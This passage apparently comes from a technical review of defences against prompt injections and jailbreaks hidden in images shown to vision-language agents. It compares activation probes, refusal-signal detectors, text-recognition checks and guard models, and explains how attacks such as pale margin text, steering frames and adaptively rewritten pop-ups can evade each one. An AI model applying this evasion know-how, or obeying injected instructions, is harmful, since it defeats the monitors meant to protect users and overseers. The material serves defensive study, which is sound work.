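So averaging the activations first does not avoid dilution. But training a probe on averages can produce a direction *w* along which clean screenshots differ very little, so that even a small shift is easy to detect. Li and colleagues' probes took 21,504 numbers per screenshot as input, which allowed for many possible directions. Training on individual tokens, or on images without small injected text, would not have favored such a direction. A visible banner is also easier to detect than a pale footnote.

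A probe that works well on familiar images may not work well on others. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the mean of the visual tokens from one collection of safe and hazardous scenes, then tested them on another. Their AUC on the new collection was between 0.48 and 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on that collection. At thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms, the rate on new images reached 79.5% in the worst case. Adjusting the threshold reduced false alarms but could not make the probes better at ranking hazardous scenes above safe ones.

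### Monitors that read only the last token

A last-token monitor doesn't have to combine scores from different parts of the image, because it reads only the activations at the position where the model begins its reply. It can detect a line of text injected in the image's margin only through the line's effect on the model's state at that position. If the model doesn't attend to the line, those activations may contain no trace of it, and not flagging the image would be correct.

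Some instructions in an image are harmful only because the user did not ask for them. Visual tokens that come before the user's request cannot reflect it. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the request, every visual token's activations stayed exactly the same at all layers. No pooling rule over those tokens can therefore distinguish a user who wants to forward an email from one who doesn't. In a longer task, the request comes before most of the screenshots, so the tokens from those screenshots can reflect it.

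To test whether the last token combines information from the image and the request, Zhang and colleagues built 600 groups of four cases. Each group paired a safe scene and a hazardous scene with two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act in it. Only acting in the hazardous scene was unsafe. A rule that used only the image or only the request could rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. Probes on the last token did so in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for SmolVLM2, a smaller model. Probes given separate readings of the image and the request, each processed by the model on its own, reached 93.0% and 85.9%. So a monitor that reads both inputs can get most of this information without the last token.

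The choice of layer made a larger difference. Those last-token results come from a layer in the first half of each model. At the final layer, the figures fell to 83.1% and 55.6%, possibly because the activations there mostly serve to predict the next word.

Dilution can also affect the last token, because the model's attention is a weighted average. *LongGuard* (2026) examined six language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. As harmless filler lengthened the input from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of attention that the deciding token gave to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. A plain mean would have diluted the passage far more, since the input grew 128-fold. When the researchers repeated the unsafe passage instead of adding filler, its share of attention did not fall, which suggests that the filler caused the drop rather than length itself.

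*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which tested detectors of false statements in text, also found that reading a single fixed position worked worse than combining many positions on long answers (median length about 740 tokens). Maximum pooling was best on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tied with mean pooling on a 70-billion-parameter one.

An injected instruction might take effect only well into the agent's reply, when it fills in the details of an action. A monitor that reads only a single token before the reply starts could miss this, so it would need to keep reading as the model writes. If the maximum score over the image tokens were high but the last-token score were ordinary, that would suggest that the image contains a hostile instruction the model has not yet started to follow.

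## What activation monitors catch when the attack is in the image

No pooling rule can help if the probe has learned to detect the wrong thing. Li and colleagues had this problem with a probe on a web agent running Qwen2.5-VL. The probe separated clean screenshots from those with an injected banner almost perfectly, but it scored banners of gibberish just as high.

### A near-perfect score on a web agent

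The researchers used 80 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded sessions on websites, with between 3 and 24 steps each. They replayed the recordings, so at every step the agent received the recorded screenshot and the correct earlier actions, even if it would have acted differently. In each task, they attacked one step in three alternative ways. They put a yellow banner with a command on the screenshot, hid a command in the page's accessibility text (descriptions of buttons and links for software such as screen readers), or added a command to a tool's output.

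A linear probe received 107,520 numbers per step, taken from six layers with five ways of reading or pooling each layer. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of injection on 48 tasks and tested it on 20 others. Each test compared 20 attacked steps with about 200 clean ones:

| Where the command was | AUC | False alarms if the probe catches 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Banner on the screenshot | 0.998 | 0.5% |
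| Accessibility text | 0.705 | 74.8% |
| Output of a tool | 0.771 | 84.2% |

A probe with more than 100,000 weights can easily memorise 48 attacked steps. It did so when the researchers randomly shuffled the training labels, but its AUC on the test tasks was then only 0.492, about chance. The AUC of 0.998 with the correct labels must therefore reflect a difference between clean and attacked screenshots that carries over to new tasks. It is still unclear which difference the probe detected.

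### What the probe responded to

A malicious banner adds a coloured rectangle, dense text and a harmful command all at once. To separate these, Li and colleagues made three control versions of every attacked screenshot. The controls had the same position, font and colour as the attack, and only the content of the banner changed. The researchers then ran the original probe on them without retraining it. The direct AUC in the table compares the malicious banners with each kind of control banner:

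| Content of the banner | AUC against clean screenshots | Direct AUC | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious command | 0.998 | – | 0.97 |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 | 1.00 |
| Harmless command | 0.993 | 0.718 | 0.83 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 | 0.12 |

The probe almost always scored malicious banners higher than empty yellow ones, so it must respond to something about the text, not just to the yellow box.

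The scrambled banners contained the characters of the malicious commands in random order. The probe ranked them no lower than the real commands, so the 0.998 is not evidence that it responds to a banner's meaning. With only 20 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible. Scrambling also preserves capital letters and punctuation, so the probe may have learned the typical look of the attack texts rather than just the density of print.

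The harmless commands were ordinary interface messages, such as a tip about a help button. The probe separated these from the malicious commands to some extent, with a confidence interval of 0.585 to 0.867. When the same screenshot appeared in both versions, the malicious one scored higher in 18 of 20 cases. The probe may be partly sensitive to meaning, although there were only five different harmless messages. Meaning alone can't explain the whole pattern, because gibberish scored higher than the harmless commands despite being no more malicious.

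That partial separation would be of little use to a live monitor, which receives one version of a screenshot and has to compare its score with a fixed threshold. Half of the harmless commands scored about 0.998 or more out of 1, so a threshold low enough to catch most attacks would also flag many ordinary notices.

An earlier control had made the probe look much more specific. Li and colleagues first tried harmless banners that matched the attack only in shape and position, and the probe barely distinguished these from clean screenshots (AUC 0.537). When they also matched the colour, font and approximate length, the AUC rose to 0.993. A probe can thus appear highly specific simply because the harmless examples look different from the attacks.

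These controls support only the claim that the probe distinguishes clean screenshots from screenshots with this kind of text banner, not the broader claim that it detects malicious instructions.

### Injections in text, and why they did not transfer

Li and colleagues compared the probe with a much simpler classifier on the two kinds of text injection. The classifier received only the step number, the lengths of the task and prompt, and the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version. It reached an AUC of 1.000 on both kinds, far above the probe.

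The result follows from the test's design. Injecting a command makes the prompt longer, so the difference in length is positive for every attacked prompt and zero for every clean one. Nobody could deploy this classifier, because a live monitor has no clean version to compare with. But it shows that a detector can solve the test without examining any content, so a high score on the test would prove little. On banners, which add almost no tokens, the same classifier reached only 0.614.

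The text probes also failed a more direct comparison with harmless inserted text of similar length. They scored the harmless text above the malicious text in 70% of tasks for accessibility text and 85% for tool output.

A probe trained on both kinds of text injection did about as well as chance on banners, with an AUC of 0.512 (confidence interval 0.399 to 0.618). A developer therefore can't assume that a probe trained on text will cover images. Such a probe might detect banners if the model represented malicious instructions the same way wherever they appeared. This result is a weak test of that idea, because the text probes had not learned to recognise malicious content, and a better text probe might transfer to banners more successfully.

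Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, argue that small training sets are part of the problem. They trained probes on many thousands of steps from text-only agents to detect whether the latest tool output contained an injection, then tested them on attacks, tasks and agent instructions absent from training. The probes' AUC was between 0.934 and 0.979 for eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. In one of these models, Qwen3-8B, the gap between training and test performance narrowed as the training set grew.

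This is good evidence that probes can generalise to unfamiliar text injections. It is weaker evidence that they detect meaning, because a probe could rely on a superficial feature shared by all the attacks and do equally well on the training and test sets. A control like the scrambled banner would test for such a feature more directly. It may also take a large training set of images like those in the study by Li and colleagues to tell whether the failure was due to the modality or the amount of data.

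### Banners in the corner

Li and colleagues placed the banner at the top of the screenshot in 24 tasks, in the middle in 25 and at the bottom right in 31. They do not report the AUC by position or size, but the overall figure sets a limit on how badly any position can have done. The AUC is an average over the attacked steps:

AUC = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₂₀) / 20

Here *aᵢ* is the share of clean steps that score below attacked step *i*. An average of 0.998 means the shortfalls from 1 add up to about 0.04, or at most 0.05 allowing for rounding. If the 20 test tasks had the same mix as the full set, about eight would have banners at the bottom right. Even if those eight caused the entire shortfall, their AUC would be at least 0.994. For any single banner, *aᵢ* is at least 0.95.

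So placing a banner in the corner was not enough to hide it from this probe. For each of the 15 combinations of wording and position, the researchers also trained the probe without that combination and then tested it on that combination. The average AUC was 0.992 and the lowest was 0.879. The probe had trained on the same position with other wordings, so this doesn't show how it would handle a new position.

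Some of the corner banners were too small to contain a readable command. Those at the bottom right were between 12 and 366 pixels wide, and five were narrower than 50. On one 43-pixel banner, the malicious and scrambled versions produced the same image. The test set included one of the narrow banners, and by the calculation above, the probe ranked it above at least 95% of clean steps. The AUC counts this as a success, although an unreadable command is very unlikely to have changed what the agent did.

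The results for banners in corners also don't extend to a pale footnote. All the banners had the same conspicuous colour as those in the training set, whereas a faint line of text changes far fewer pixels, and by much less.

### HiddenDetect and the signs of a refusal

Monitors for jailbreaks do not have to detect an injection. They try to detect that the model is processing a request it ought to refuse. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, read this from the last position of the prompt. At each layer, they convert the activation into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, as if the model were about to write its answer from that layer. They then compare these scores with a *refusal vector*, which contains a 1 for each of 20 words or word fragments, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and a 0 for everything else:

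refusal signal at layer l = cosine similarity(word scores at layer l, refusal vector)

The detector adds up this signal over the layers where it best separates harmful from harmless requests. Jiang and colleagues chose those layers using only 12 example prompts. The table shows the AUC for requests from FigStep, as typed text and as images of text, and for the pictures in MM-SafetyBench:

| Model | FigStep requests as text | FigStep images | MM-SafetyBench |
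|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 |
| CogVLM | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 |

FigStep requests were harder to detect as images than as text in all three models. Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreaks produced a weaker refusal signal than direct requests did, and that adding generated pictures made the signal peak in even later layers, which likely explains the difference. A monitor that reads the wrong layers can miss the signal altogether. On FigStep images, a version of the detector scored 0.830 with the selected layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 with only the unselected layers.

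The image results lack the kind of control that Li and colleagues used. All the safe images came from MM-Vet, a general test of questions about pictures, so the detector may have benefited from differences in format between the safe images and the attacks. This is less of a worry for typed text, where half of the 300 safe requests imitated FigStep's step-by-step format.

None of these attacks used content that the user would overlook. The nearest case is a picture with a harmful phrase along the bottom edge, but the user prompts the model to read that phrase, so attending to it is part of the task.

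### Detecting attacks that were not in the training data

*Learning to Detect* takes a different approach to unfamiliar jailbreaks. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, train one linear probe per layer on ordinary safe and unsafe requests. Together the probes give every input a profile, a list of how unsafe it looks at each layer. A small second network then learns to compress and reconstruct the profiles of safe inputs only. It reconstructs unfamiliar profiles badly, and the size of the error serves as the alarm score:

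alarm score = |profile − reconstructed profile|²

The researchers tested the method on five attacks that it had never encountered in training. The table compares it with HiddenDetect on Qwen2.5-VL. The last column uses safe inputs from MM-Vet2, a test of more complex questions about pictures, instead of the simpler SEED-Bench:

| Attack | HiddenDetect, AUC | HiddenDetect, share caught at 1% false alarms | *Learning to Detect*, AUC | *Learning to Detect*, AUC with MM-Vet2 |
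|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML (request encrypted across image and text) | 0.337 | 0% | 1.000 | 0.936 |
| JOOD (unfamiliar transformations of the input) | 0.851 | 8.3% | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| HADES (harmful picture with a computed pattern) | 0.915 | 20.5% | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| VAJM (computed pattern in the image) | 0.744 | 14.8% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| UMK (computed pattern with added text) | 0.533 | 0% | 1.000 | 0.988 |

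The detector's AUC of 0.337 is worse than guessing, because inputs with the MML attack usually produced a weaker refusal signal than safe questions did. The AUC also depends on which safe questions are used. The same detector reached 0.576 on MML when the safe inputs came from MM-Vet2.

The difference between the first two columns of figures shows why AUC alone can mislead. HiddenDetect usually ranked HADES attacks above safe inputs, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it caught only a fifth of the attacks. At the same false-alarm rate, *Learning to Detect* caught at least 99.8% of each type of attack on all three models tested, with SEED-Bench as the safe set.

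That near-perfect record depends on easy safe inputs. Liang and colleagues chose a practical threshold for each model using a third set of harmless questions. For Qwen2.5-VL, the threshold was 0.071. Safe questions from SEED-Bench had an average alarm score of 0.008, but those from MM-Vet2 averaged 0.106, which is above the threshold. The MM-Vet2 averages also exceeded the thresholds for the other two models. The detector would therefore raise false alarms on at least some, and possibly many, of the MM-Vet2 questions, even though it still scores most attacks higher.

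Liang and colleagues don't describe any of the five attacks as confined to a margin or a corner. Their results show that a monitor can detect jailbreaks that are new to it, but not whether it can detect inconspicuous ones.

A third detector covers prompt injections in images as well as jailbreaks. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, also read the last position. For each layer, they find the most similar activations in a collection of labelled examples and calculate what share of them came from attacks. The alarm score is the average over a range of layers. They report performance as F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms:

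F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)

On images, the detector reached an F1 of 0.99 with Microsoft's Phi-3.5 model and raised no false alarms. With Google's Gemma-4-E2B, it reached only 0.68 using a threshold borrowed from other models, but 0.98 after the researchers adjusted the threshold for Gemma. The activations therefore already contained enough information to separate most attacks from harmless inputs. In one of the two sets of injections, Azov and colleagues had drawn the attack as an image of text, so the text was the main content of the picture rather than a detail in the margin. The harmless images again came from general visual question-answering tests.

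### Watching the direction that a frame changes

Bissenali and colleagues' altered picture frames are the clearest case of peripheral content in these experiments. A defender who knows a frame's steering direction can monitor activations along that direction.

Each probe measured how far the activation at the last position of the prompt extends in a given direction. It raised an alarm when this value left the range observed with the unaltered frame, which was set to allow 5% false alarms. On 96 new prompts, a probe on the frame's own direction raised an alarm 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the frame. Probes on random directions had a much lower median detection rate, between 6% and 49%. A frame of random noise, changed by the same amount as the real ones, set off the alarm at most 7% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

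The low rate for noise contrasts with the web banner results, where Li and colleagues' probe gave high scores to gibberish that looked like an attack. The probes on steering directions responded to the frame's effect on the model rather than to the alteration itself.

A defender may not need to guess the exact direction. Probes on the directions for other personas often raised an alarm too, because the directions overlap, with cosine similarities between 0.12 and 0.48. But the test gave the monitor an unusually good baseline, since its normal range came from the same kind of frame without the attack. A live monitor has to cover all kinds of photographs, documents and screenshots, and the probe values for these probably vary more.

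The main blind spot is that a frame can change the signal a monitor relies on. With the compliance frame, the AUC for distinguishing harmful from harmless requests along the refusal direction fell from 0.99 to 0.55.

### Must content that steers a model leave a trace?

An attack in an image can't change the model's behaviour without changing its activations. The model computes the probabilities for its next word from a single activation, the one at the last position after the last layer. If a line of text in the margin changes those probabilities, it must have changed that activation. The same is true of computed patterns, and of any position in the image. This alone doesn't show that a monitor inside the model will always detect the attack.

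But a monitor never gets to compare the two cases. It receives only one of them, and has to recognise from that one input that something is wrong. Suppose the line shifts the activation by a vector *d*. The score of a linear probe with weights *w* then changes by

w · d = |w| × |d| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between *w* and *d*. The alarm sounds only if this change pushes the score past the threshold.

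In several experiments, image attacks left an easily found trace in the model's activations. *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector based on one "attacking direction" that separates images with computed patterns from harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues showed that a defender can find such a direction without the original image. They compared each attention head's activity with its average on clean images and removed the direction in which the attacked image deviated. This stopped 93% of the successful attacks of one type and 43% of another, not far from their results with the original image.

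The full defence, AVERT, also checks whether the model's answer depends on the deviation. It removes the most unusual directions and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. It also tests whether the answer would be just as likely if the user had asked an unrelated question. On the data used to develop it, this check flagged 99.5% of successful attacks and 5.2% of answers to clean images. In the main tests, where the attackers knew the model but not the defence, at most 0.6% of attacks on average still worked.

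An injection can also remain detectable in a model's activations when the model obeys it. Dong and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite text injections and kept the versions that misled the agent. Their existing probes detected these with an AUC of 0.999 in Qwen3-8B and 0.992 in Gemma-4-31B. When the researchers used the probe to decide when to insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, the success rate of attacks on one model fell from 34.6% to zero.

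### Where the argument fails

A monitor can miss a large change in activations if it measures them along the wrong direction. In the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-VL's activations, a random direction typically picks up only about 1/60 of a shift (1/√3584). HiddenDetect has a related limitation because it detects signs of refusal. A model would not normally refuse an instruction to choose a different product, so the instruction may produce no such signs.

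Li and colleagues tested a monitor that flags unusual activations in any direction, and it detected their banners no better than guessing. They calculated the normal average and variation of each of 21,504 numbers from clean screenshots, then measured how far a new screenshot deviated overall. The AUC was between 0.43 and 0.52 across the various ways of reading the activations. A trained probe detected the same banners almost perfectly.

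Arithmetic makes this gap less surprising. Suppose a banner shifts ten of the 21,504 numbers by three standard deviations each, and the numbers vary independently. The squared deviations of a clean screenshot add up to about 21,504, with a standard deviation of

√(2 × 21,504) ≈ 207

The banner adds 10 × 3² = 90 to that total, less than half of the normal variation. If a probe adds up only the ten numbers the banner changes, its sum shifts by 30, which is more than nine times the standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. The banner changes the activations in both cases, but only a monitor that targets those ten numbers can distinguish the change from normal variation.

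The shift may also be too small. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve, the share of attacks that a monitor catches depends on the shift and the threshold like this:

| Shift in standard deviations | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 3% |
| 1 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% |

An attack needs a smaller shift when the model's decision was already close. Suppose an agent is choosing between two similar products, and the difference between their raw scores is *g*. The chance that it picks the first is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ). Moving *g* from 0.2 to −0.2 lowers that chance from 55% to 45%, so the agent now favours the second product. Lowering the chance that a model refuses a request from 95% to 5% takes a change of about 6 in the score difference, 15 times as much. A monitor is therefore more likely to miss a nudge between two acceptable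 options than a complete reversal of the model's behaviour.

An attack may also alter the signal that the monitor reads, as the compliance frame did. This is a particular problem for monitors that read the model's own reaction. A jailbreak succeeds by preventing a refusal, so a detector that looks for signs of refusal relies on a signal that a successful attack tends to weaken. Liang and colleagues found that attacks lower the unsafe scores in many layers but usually leave them above those of safe inputs, and their detector uses the remaining difference. Dong and colleagues' probes have an advantage here because they detect the presence of an injection rather than the model's response to it.

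Attackers who know about a monitor might deliberately reduce the trace it detects. Li and colleagues expect that someone with access to their probe's weights could defeat it, and Liang and colleagues call attacks on internal representations an open problem. Most of the detection rates above are for attacks not designed to evade the monitor.

Finally, the argument is certain only for the activation that produces the altered word. An instruction that takes effect late in a reply could therefore escape HiddenDetect, SALLIE and the probes for steering directions, which all read the last position of the prompt. Li and colleagues planned to measure an injection's effect on the agent one step later, but their replay supplied the correct action at every step, which erased any such effect.

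### When the position of the content is to blame

Content in a margin can escape a monitor for reasons that have nothing to do with the margin. A miss counts as peripheral only if the monitor would have caught the same content in a larger, bolder or more central form, and the content changes the model's behaviour either way. By this standard, some of the possible failures are peripheral and others aren't:

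| Missed content | Would making it more prominent help the monitor? | Reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|
| A short line whose high scores disappear in an average | Yes, if the line covers more tokens | Peripheral (size) |
| A line in a region to which the probe gives little weight | Yes, if the line moves | Peripheral (position) |
| An instruction to choose another product, checked by a probe for harmful requests | No | The probe detects something else |
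| An MML jailbreak, checked by HiddenDetect | No, the request is already the main content | The refusal signal is weak |
| A harmful request sent with a compliance frame | Probably not | The frame alters the signal |
| A slight nudge between two similar products | Only if it also makes the nudge stronger | The shift is below the threshold |

Moving a line to the centre would not help a monitor that takes a plain average. Only more tokens or higher scores would.

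Experiments have demonstrated the misses in the fourth and fifth rows. None of these image studies demonstrated the peripheral misses in the first two rows, though the arithmetic of pooling and results on long text prompts make them plausible. When researchers put picture frames or corner banners at the edge of an image, a monitor trained on or aimed at that kind of content usually found them. Both were much easier to detect than a pale line of small print would be, because the frames took up almost a quarter of the visual tokens and the banners were yellow.

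None of these studies did all three things needed to measure the effect of position: placing the same instruction in the centre and at the edge of the image, keeping only the cases in which the agent obeyed, and comparing how often the monitor raised an alarm.

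## Checks that examine the whole image

A developer can also inspect the image itself instead of the model's reaction to it. This check covers the footer as well as the headline, regardless of what the agent attends to. It can still fail if it doesn't read some of the text or classifies harmful text as harmless.

### Reading the text and classifying it

The most direct check runs text-recognition software over the screenshot and passes the words to a classifier that looks for injected instructions. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SnapGuard* with the text-recognition model DeepSeek-OCR and five text classifiers, on images from eight kinds of attack. The best classifier, PromptArmor, caught 29% of the attacks on average, and the others caught at most 7%. False alarm rates were 2% or less.

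The explanation Du and colleagues give for the misses, that many attacks contain no explicit instruction, can't be complete. Their test follows the hand-labelled collection in *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where all 216 pop-up texts contain explicit instructions. PromptArmor caught none of the pop-ups, although it caught more than three-quarters of another set of explicit injections. Either DeepSeek-OCR garbled the pop-ups or the classifier misjudged them. A classifier error is plausible because, in tests reported in *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), PromptArmor flagged 88% of pages with hostile pop-ups but also about 88% of harmless ones.

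How long the check takes depends mostly on the program that reads the text. DeepSeek-OCR took 79 seconds per screenshot, far too long for an agent that acts every few seconds. Tesseract, an older and simpler program, took under two seconds to read each image twice.

### SnapGuard

Du and colleagues' own detector uses Tesseract and needs only the screenshot. It first measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the page:

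variation = mean of g² − (mean of g)²

Here *g* is how steeply the brightness changes at a pixel. Du and colleagues observed that attacked images tend to be unusually smooth, so the detector raises an alarm when the variation is low. They set the threshold to allow 5% false alarms.

Next, the detector reads the text in the original screenshot and in a copy where it has inverted every pixel brighter than 240 out of 255. Pale grey letters at 230 differ from a white background at 255 by only 25 steps. In the copy, the background turns black while the letters stay at 230, which makes them easy to read. Inversion doesn't increase the contrast when the letters and background fall on the same side of the cut-off. Finally, the detector searches the combined text for phrases such as requests for passwords or orders to abandon the user's task.

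SnapGuard caught 66% of the attacks on average, or 57% without the inverted copy. It took 1.8 seconds per image and needed no graphics processor. But it also flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, which would interrupt an agent often.

The first measurement averages over the whole page, so it can dilute a local change as mean pooling does. One attack in the test alters product photographs with computed patterns. SnapGuard caught 75% of the altered photographs when they were tested alone, but only 13% of the screenshots of pages that contained them. A pale line of text in the margin would also barely change the average, so SnapGuard would have to rely on text recognition to catch it.

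### Guard models

A guard model is a second vision-language model that reads each page while the agent decides what to do. The guard in *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) receives the user's task, a screenshot and the page's HTML, then writes out its reasoning followed by a verdict. If it flags the page, the software asks the user before carrying out the agent's action. In some of its misses, the guard identified the injection early in its reasoning but later dropped it and cleared the page.

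WARD takes the same inputs but is smaller, with 0.8 or 2 billion parameters, and Cao and colleagues trained it on far more data. They put hostile text into footers, banners, pop-ups, comments and emails, and harmless text into the same kinds of places. This makes it harder for the guard to learn only what an inserted box looks like, as the probe trained on yellow banners may have done. The table shows their results for both guards and for general models that they simply asked to act as guards:

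| Guard | Attacks caught, WARD's test set | False alarms, WARD's test set | Attacks caught, VPI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 99.7% | 1.3% | 100% |
| WebAgentGuard, 8 billion | 85.2% | 1.3% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 3.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | 5.1% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | 16.5% | 95.4% |

WARD's test set comes from the same process as its training data, which favours WARD. VPI-Bench, a separate collection of visual injections, is a fairer comparison. The general models did well on both test sets without special training.

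During tasks with no attack, WARD raised false alarms on 0.2% to 0.4% of steps, compared with 5% to 14% for WebAgentGuard. WARD needed about 2.4 seconds per step, less than any of the agents it accompanied, so it caused no delay. Chen and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds for the larger version of WebAgentGuard, but Cao and colleagues measured about 10, longer than most agents took.

WARD's training included footer text, but Cao and colleagues don't report detection by position, size or contrast. A guard model's attention and the text it can read may differ from the agent's, so it could miss a footnote that the agent reads. A small guard model isn't necessarily worse at reading small text, since a small Qwen model was the most responsive to 6-pixel text in the Cisco study. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that WARD may miss computed patterns, which contain no readable instruction.

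### How the defences fare when attackers adapt

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested these detectors against pop-ups that look like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again. The button leads to a file download, a fake sign-in page or a page that asks for permissions, but the screenshot does not show its destination. Six pop-ups, three destinations and ten websites give 180 pages for each of two agents, both running on Qwen3-VL-8B. One agent receives only screenshots, and the other also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields.

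The attacks came in two forms. The fixed pop-ups were the same for every defence. For the adaptive ones, a language model that knew how the defence worked revised the pop-up's text and the page's background, using the defence's responses, for up to ten rounds. The table shows how often the agent went all the way, for example by typing into the fake sign-in form, before any alarm:

| Defence | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive | Agent with page elements, fixed | Agent with page elements, adaptive |
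|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction (compares each action with the user's task) | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Worked examples of caution in the agent's prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Warnings in the agent's prompt (three versions) | 96.5–98.7% | 98.7–99.3% | 89.4–93.7% | 94.8–97.4% |

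SnapGuard performed best against the fixed pop-ups but lost most of its advantage once the attacker adapted. Nearly all its alarms came from the smoothness measurement, which uniform borders in the screenshots often triggered, so its early success owed little to recognising the pop-ups. Against adaptive attacks, the worked examples were the best defence for the screenshot agent and DeAction was the best for the other agent, but about 70% of attacks still succeeded. Averaged over all the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded 92% of the time against each agent.

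Attacks became a few points more successful even against three simple detectors from WAInjectBench that had raised no alarm on the fixed pages, so evasion does not explain all of the increase. The revised pop-ups probably also persuaded the agent more often.

WARD failed on the new benchmark, although Cao and colleagues' own adaptive attacks got past its 2-billion-parameter version in only 3% of cases within ten attempts. Their procedure discarded any attack that a checking model did not recognise as a malicious injection, so it may have removed harmless-looking attacks like those in the new benchmark, where the visible text is innocuous. WARD's published method also keeps only the text and tag names from the HTML, so it would lose the address behind the button. When Zhang and colleagues used older pop-ups that state their malicious aim openly, WARD stopped every attack that would otherwise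 have succeeded.

They also retrained WARD on their own attack pages. Successful attacks fell to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the other agent. The retrained guard had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general.

The detectors raised no false alarms on clean pages or ordinary cookie banners in 60 runs per agent. DeAction objected in only 5 of these 60 runs with the screenshot agent, but it objected in 43 of 60 with the other agent, the one it had protected. The clean pages covered only ten websites, which may be why SnapGuard did better here than on Du and colleagues' larger set.

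The benchmark's pop-ups are large and central, so it does not test marginal content. The guards failed because nothing visible showed that the pop-ups were attacks, and moving them to a corner would not make their purpose any clearer.

### Changing the image before the model reads it

A computed pattern depends on exact pixel values and positions, so a slight change to every incoming image may disable it without anyone detecting it. Bissenali and colleagues tried this against their compliance frames on Qwen2.5-VL. A half-pixel blur cut the score of an ordinary frame from 0.39 to 0.16 and cost the model no accuracy on questions about clean images. They then made a robust frame, which they had trained to withstand blur, noise and compression:

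| Change to the image | Harmful compliance with the robust frame | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 70% |
| Blur of 1.5 pixels | about 0.07 | 64% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | about 0.07 | 60% |
| Shrinking to half size and enlarging again | 0.15 | 66% |
| Random crop to 98% of each side | 0.09–0.15 | 68% |
| Shift of two pixels | 0.09–0.15 | Not reported |

Without any attack, the compliance score is 0.07. Blur and compression therefore still work against the robust frame, but only at strengths that reduce the model's performance. A small crop barely affects performance and removes most of the frame's effect by misaligning it with the token grid, as the two-pixel shift does.

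This advantage may not last. Bissenali and colleagues call training through shifts a natural next step, and the same approach has already produced frames that survive mild blur.

None of these experiments included readable text, but there is little reason to expect the simple image changes to stop it. A two-pixel shift leaves every letter intact. Cropping a page 1,000 pixels tall to 98% removes 20 rows, split at random between top and bottom. A line of print occupying the rows 4 to 12 pixels from the bottom edge would disappear completely about 40% of the time, while a line 30 pixels from the edge would always remain. The crop could also remove a real button, and the software would have to correct the agent's click positions afterwards.

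Blur can make small print illegible, as the Cisco experiments with blurred requests suggest, but it also obscures legitimate footnotes of the same size. Resizing can help an attacker, because some instructions become visible only after software shrinks the image, as earlier work mentioned by Zhang and colleagues describes. A text-recognition check should therefore read the version the model receives, after any resizing, as well as the original.

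### What each check covers

The checks and the activation monitors have different strengths:

| Content | Text recognition and classifier | Guard model | Small shift or crop | Activation monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible text with an openly hostile instruction | Caught some sets of attacks and missed others | Caught nearly all with WARD | Little effect expected | Caught nearly all banners in one small test |
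| The same text, small or pale, in a margin | Depends on legibility | Not tested separately | Little effect unless the crop removes it | Not tested |
| Text that looks like an ordinary notice | Unlikely to catch it | WARD missed nearly all | Little effect expected | Not tested |
| Computed pattern in a border | Nothing to read | Outside WARD's design | Removed most of the effect in one model | Caught 91–100% when the defender knew the direction |

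For readable text in a margin, a guard model or a text-recognition check is currently the better choice, because researchers can train and test it directly on the words. For unreadable patterns, the evidence for activation monitors is stronger. SnapGuard caught one attack that changes pixels imperceptibly 53% of the time, but Liu and colleagues found that most of the 12 detectors they tested largely failed on such attacks.

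Running both kinds of check would cover more but cause more interruptions. If a guard raises a false alarm on 0.25% of screenshots and a monitor on 1%, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 50-screenshot task is about 47%. Liu and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they combined detectors, but false alarms rose only slightly.

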